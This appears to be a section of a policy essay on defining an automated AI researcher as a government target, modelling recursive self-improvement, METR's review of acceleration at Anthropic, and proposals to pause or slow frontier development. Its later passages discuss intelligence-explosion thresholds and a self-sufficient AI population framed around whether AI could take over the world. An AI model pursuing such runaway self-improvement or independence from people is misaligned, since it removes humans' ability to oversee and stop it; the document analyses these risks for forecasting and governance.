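The level of OpenAI's target on Epoch's scale depends on which of its descriptions is used. A researcher that works "under human supervision" sounds like AL4, and Anthropic had already automated about a quarter of its research at that level as of August 2026. A "fully automated" researcher sounds like AL5, where Anthropic had automated nothing.

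### Two rejected papers

Both companies were reporting on themselves, mostly about everyday tasks. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether an agent could answer an open research question. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

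For each paper, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for the conference. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave one a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject").

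The agents did all the engineering, including fixing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' initial ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests and settled for less interesting ones. The agent working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to one method after 5. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents spent less than half of their budget for using the model, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

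Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but this agent mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan helped lead the study, and the paper discloses that some of its core team doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Stronger models have since come out. The study also cannot show how much of AI development requires this kind of open-ended research, since companies might make rapid progress just by improving measurable scores. Still, its main finding agrees with the account of OpenAI's staff, who in November credited people with most of the important ideas.

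The study is consistent with OpenAI's claim about the intern, which covers only "well-defined" tasks. But it suggests that the step from intern to researcher is large, because much of a researcher's job is working out what the well-defined tasks should be.

### Better than the best engineer, and thirty times faster

The AI Futures Project defined a more demanding set of milestones for the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Its "superhuman coder" does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. A "superhuman AI researcher" meets a similar standard for the whole job of the best human researcher, including the choice of experiments. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is vastly better than the best human researcher.

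These definitions include speed, cost and a human standard, all of which OpenAI leaves out. They also separate coding from research judgment, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues found. OpenAI could plausibly announce an automated researcher in 2028 that worked under supervision and was no better than an average employee, but the AI Futures Project would not count it as a superhuman researcher.

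However, the AI Futures Project designed the milestones for forecasting and did not supply a test for them. Officials could time a system as it wrote code, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it chose experiments as well as the company's best researcher. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts rely on benchmarks with clear-cut answers, and that OpenAI's agents handle much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. If he is right, a government should draw its test from real work.

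### Writing an acceptance test

None of these definitions would let an official accept or refuse delivery the way the US Army could with gun-laying radar. An acceptance test for an automated researcher would have to specify at least five things. The values below are invented, and a government could reasonably choose others.

| What the test must settle | A possible value | How another choice could change the result |
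|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 tasks drawn at random from laboratories' records, plus 100 open questions from unpublished papers | Without the open questions, the test would omit the work that agents seem to do worst |
| Share of work | 90% of the 300 tasks, weighted by the hours people used to spend on them, with at least half in every phase | Weighted by the amount of text that agents produce, planning would hardly count |
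| Human help | Written instructions at the start and nothing afterward | If helped successes had counted, OpenAI's total for four-to-eight-hour tasks would have more than doubled |
| Quality | Experts accept at least 60 of the 100 papers | A workshop would accept weaker papers than a leading conference |
| Verification | An outside body chooses the tasks, runs the system and records every attempt | A developer could run the system many times and report only the successes |

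Applying the quality standard reliably would take a lot of expert time. Suppose the test used 20 papers and required experts to accept 12. A system whose papers were good enough half the time would pass by luck in about one test out of four. With 100 papers and a pass mark of 60, its chance would fall to about 3%. At the budget Kirgis and colleagues used, 100 papers would cost at most $300,000 in model use, which is trivial for a crash program. But an expert would need days to grade each paper, and the ideal graders are the few people who have already spent months on the same question.

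Experts also disagree about which papers are good. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. The testers could allow for this by mixing the system's papers with papers by people and not telling the experts which were which. The system would pass if the experts accepted its papers about as often as the human ones, and the government would not need to define good research in the abstract.

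Outside verification has a recent precedent, which shows that access to a company's internal data and employees can reveal things its own publications do not. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied internal data at Anthropic and interviewed employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that a risk report Anthropic had published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

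But METR could not publish all its evidence, because Anthropic redacted parts of the report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. A government that paid for the system could insist on seeing everything, but the public would then have to trust the government.

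METR also had no authority to issue a verdict. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood. A contract would need to specify whose interpretation was binding.

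### Does the difficulty of defining AGI come back?

To test for an automated AI researcher, officials would have to choose weights, a pass mark and a limit on human help, much as they would for an AGI score. But the job already exists, and employers know a good deal about what they want from it. If laboratories would rather lose 40% of a team than lose their agents, that is relevant to how well the agents do the job. There is no comparable employer for "all cognitive tasks", which is partly why Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Goertzel could look for quite different properties in AGI.

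The job will also change during the program. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time. A test that followed these changes would keep getting harder and might never end. A government could instead fix the list of tasks when it signed the contract, which would give the program a definite end. But it might then receive a system that was excellent at the AI research of 2026 after the field had moved on, as happened with Japan's Fifth Generation computers.

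Research judgment is the hardest part of the target to specify. A test limited to well-defined tasks would be fairly easy to write and grade, but a system could pass it and still depend on people for ideas. Such a system might not produce the other capabilities that make the target attractive. A test that included choosing research questions would match the purpose better, but it would depend more on experts' opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor identified a similar trade-off in definitions of AGI.

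The trade-off is less severe for an automated AI researcher, because experts can compare its papers with human work on the same questions. A government could write a usable acceptance test within months and run it well before the technology had spread through the economy. That makes an automated researcher a much better target than AGI. But passing the test would show only that the system could do AI research. The success of a program aimed at codebreaking or new medicines would still depend on whether that research led to them.

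## Self-sustaining AI progress as a counterpart to critical mass

An automated AI researcher would matter most if it could build a better one, which could then build a better one still. This possibility gives supporters of an AGI program their best answer to the critics, which is that even if AI has no natural end point, it may have a natural threshold beyond which AI-driven research keeps speeding itself up. Like the critical mass of uranium-235, this threshold would be a fact for researchers to discover, not a pass mark set by a committee.

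The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, complained that hardly anyone had treated this claim formally. He thought the key issue was how much intelligence a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

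People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for several different things, including any feedback from AI to better AI, improvement without human involvement, and growth that keeps accelerating. By the loosest of these definitions, it began years ago. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power.

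### Shorter or longer doublings

Economists already had an equation for how research improves a technology, and they have applied it to AI software. Let S be the level of the software, so that when S doubles, developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is one doubling of S about every nine months. The standard model of its growth rate is:

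$$\frac{\dot S}{S} = c\,R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

Here R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, for example, software that is twice as good improves half as fast in percentage terms for the same effort.

While people do the research, R grows only as companies hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S and the equation becomes:

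$$\frac{\dot S}{S} \propto S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up as the software improves if λ/β is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows what happens when β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| λ | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 12 months | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 4.7 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
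| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 30 years |

With λ at 1.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 64 months. Cunningham and colleagues call this case, where capability becomes infinite in a finite time, an "intelligence explosion". No real system can do that, so the model must become inaccurate before then.

It depends on the strong assumptions that AI does every part of the research, that λ and β stay constant, and that computing power stays fixed without holding the research back. The last is demanding because researchers test ideas by training models. If each idea needs a week on thousands of chips, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Shortages of data or good human judgment could also slow the research.

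In practice, computing power is growing. The world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, so progress could speed up just because companies are buying more chips. Better AI also earns money that pays for chips, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this slower loop could push progress past the threshold even if software improvement alone would not. Where the threshold lies depends on how much of the economy one counts as part of the loop.

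### How the ratio differs from k

The ratio λ/β plays much the same role as k, the average number of further fissions that one fission causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, brings the two even closer with a "reproduction number" that also has its threshold at 1:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

In this formula, a is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that carries through testing and training to the next system, and σ is how quickly progress gets harder. If the formula's value is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one generation of AI to the next.

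Physicists could calculate k from fixed constants, which they measured more accurately over time. Researchers have to estimate λ and β from a few years of records in which the staff, the chips and the methods all changed at once, so the margin of error is wide. The true values may also change, because a new kind of model could make improvements easy to find again, or researchers could use up the easy ones. Burtsev shows that a process can rise above the threshold and later fall back below it.

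A crash program might also have less influence over the AI threshold than the Manhattan Project had over critical mass. Adding uranium to a sphere raises k. In Burtsev's simplest model, adding chips or researchers speeds up progress but leaves the reproduction number unchanged, because researchers also exhaust the easy improvements faster. A government could try to raise that number by paying for better research agents or quicker ways to check their work, but it might not get them.

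Several programs might cross the threshold together even if none could alone. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 on their own. If each also gains 0.5 from the other's published papers, tools and departing staff, their combined number is 1.1, and progress would sustain itself across the industry.

The crossing to self-sustaining progress would also be hard to see. A bomb's chain reaction is over almost instantly, so the difference between k just below 1 and k well above it is obvious. A generation of AI takes months. If the reproduction number were 1.1 and each generation took six months, the effect of an improvement would grow by at most 10% every half-year, which an outsider could easily mistake for ordinary progress. Burtsev also points out that the crossing need not happen at any particular level of capability, so a benchmark score cannot reveal it.

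### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that progress would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9%, roughly 60% of that threshold, and that it has been rising. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and meant as a first draft.

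The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He relies heavily on OpenAI's records of its own research. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Benchmarks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol should manage four-hour tasks about 80% of the time, but in OpenAI's real research, tasks had to be as short as around 15 minutes for the same success rate. Naam concedes that the two sets of tasks differ, and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

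Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the wider debate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at addition to solving a famous open problem within about three years. Patel may be right that persistent searching will uncover many improvements people have missed, but this does not show how many there are.

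The supply matters because AI agents seem to be picking the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and cites several experts who think agents have so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two steps costing $50 million each, and AI can improve only one. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million. Further progress on it can't bring the total below $50 million, so the spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the other step too.

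### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published in November. METR compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress over the previous year and a half. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the rate had risen 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

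According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Infobae's Spanish-language report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

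Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

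Within three months Anthropic went from saying that it was below the threshold to saying that it had met it:

| Date in 2026 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports an acceleration of less than a factor of 2 |
| November 2 | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR calculates that the unpublished version of the August report implied a factor of 1.97 |
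| November 9 | Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. The factor was 1.97 and the threshold was 2, so small choices about the baseline could determine whether the models had crossed it.

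A safety policy can reasonably take expected acceleration into account, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But a government could hardly accept delivery on the basis of expectations. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic redacted them and most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

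A doubling of speed does not show that progress has become self-sustaining, however. Suppose that research effort also grows steadily because companies keep adding chips. If λ/β is below 1, the feedback from AI does not run away, but it does raise the long-run growth rate, by a factor of:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda/\beta}$$

At a ratio of 0.5, growth ends up twice as fast as it would be without the feedback, and at 0.9 it ends up ten times as fast. A twofold acceleration at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop that is only halfway to the threshold. The Los Alamos experimenters used the same mathematics to judge how close a sphere was to critical mass.

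The formula is crude, but it helps in judging the competing estimates. With Cunningham and colleagues' figure of about 60%, growth would eventually be 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range. A loop as weak as the one Naam describes would speed up growth by at most about a quarter. METR's finding, published two months after his post, is evidence against his view, though the lowest of METR's estimates is consistent with it.

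Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on METR's study, draws a bolder conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She reports that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A single doubling cannot establish whether the acceleration will compound.

### Skeptics and believers want a warning

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up its own development without limit. They expect bottlenecks in collecting data from people, in learning from the real world, and in computing power and cost. They also think researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect the ones that lead to breakthroughs. But they concede that recursive self-improvement might be possible and might have some sudden effects even if wider adoption stayed slow, so they want early warning systems for it.

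This is an important concession from two critics who deny that AGI is a milestone. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture self-improvement, since AGI might arrive long before or long after it. A specialized system that was superb at optimizing training code could drive a strong self-improvement loop while knowing nothing about medicine or law. Conversely, a system could match people at almost everything and still make AI research only slightly faster, if chips were the bottleneck. A government that feared or wanted to reach the threshold of self-sustaining progress would therefore learn little from an AGI score.

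Researchers who take an intelligence explosion more seriously want a warning too. In September 2026 more than 20 of them published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They included Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek news report, those who work for AI companies signed in a personal capacity.

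They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models, because developers can copy an AI system and run the copies at the same time. Years of progress might then take months or less. They also name limits that could prevent this, including hardware, diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating everything. In the standard model, however, even such a huge increase in R would bring only a temporary burst of progress if λ/β were below 1.

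Hinton and his co-authors propose rules that would produce some of the missing measurements by requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues want similar data. They say that tracking the strength of the loop and predicting when it might cross 1 is arguably the most important empirical task. Hinton and his co-authors want advance warning so that governments can slow the process down, with limits on how fast capabilities may grow and the power to stop risky experiments.

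### An AI population that needs no people

Cotra has proposed a different threshold, based on physical survival. In an early 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting machines that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks one might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

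The standard requires far more than doing desk work well. Robots would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips with lithography machines and build the data centers to hold them. As easy sources of energy and materials ran out, the AI systems would have to invent new ones. A high benchmark score would not be enough to meet this standard, which is pass-or-fail and depends on whether the whole system could keep itself going.

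Self-sufficiency resembles a chain reaction even more closely than research feedback does, because each generation of machines must at least replace itself. It is also a separate condition, since AI research could accelerate for years while people still ran the power stations, and a robot economy could maintain itself without its AI improving. Cotra deliberately leaves an intelligence explosion out of her definition, though she expects one.

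Nobody can test the criterion directly, because that would require removing all the people. Inspectors could instead list the supply-chain jobs that people still did and try to judge which ones the machines could take over. Cotra expects a period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody knows whether the few remaining workers are replaceable. Her definition therefore has unclear cases too, although the uncertainty is about engineering and not the meaning of a word.

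A laboratory could not deliver such a population either. Cotra notes that an AI system might be able to run the whole supply chain while companies still employed people to do it, and the population would then not yet be self-sufficient. She considers this dependence on deployment an advantage, because she expects companies to automate quickly once they can. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect automation to take much longer.

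She wants to forecast whether AI could take over the world. Machines that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop working, so self-sufficiency changes the danger. Why a government would pay for it is less clear. A state might want automated mines and chip factories, but it would gain nothing from being able to keep them running after all its citizens were dead.

### A product or a process?

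Research feedback is the more plausible goal for a crash program, but it cannot be delivered as a single system. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts a system as making a recursive gain if it helps produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Recursive self-improvement then requires such gains to continue along a sequence of systems. A contractor could deliver the first system, but the government would have to wait for later ones to learn whether it had started recursive self-improvement.

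The cleanest test would be to stop hiring and stop adding chips, then see whether each doubling still took less time than the last. With the figures in the top row of the earlier table, three doublings would take about two and a half years. A company racing its competitors would be reluctant to go without new chips for that long, and a successful test would start the process that many researchers fear.

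The Manhattan Project ran the equivalent test in December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago withdrew a control rod from a pile of uranium and graphite, and the neutron count kept climbing instead of leveling off as it had before. The team had produced the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which they shut down within half an hour. The reaction was a milestone, but the deliverable was a bomb, which took another two and a half years.

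A government that reached the AI threshold would also need the process to produce something. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the acceleration might stay "narrow", with AI rapidly improving at optimizing algorithms and other tasks that are easy to check, but not at the broader work that economies depend on. A state that wanted new medicines or military plans might therefore cross the threshold without getting them. Even if it did get them, officials could not tell from the threshold when they had enough. A bomb stops its own chain reaction by blowing apart, whereas AI progress would continue until something it needed ran short, no improvements were left, or people stopped it.

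Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law to slow the process down, and he set out principles for it on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), these include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rod.

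The comparison is slightly off because a control rod lowers k by absorbing neutrons, while a delay in Burtsev's model slows the build-up of gains without changing the reproduction number. Suppose the number were 1.5 and an improvement took four months to reach the next generation. Its effect could then grow by at most half every four months, and a 90-day wait would lengthen that interval to about seven months. People would have more time to study each model, but the process would still be above the threshold.
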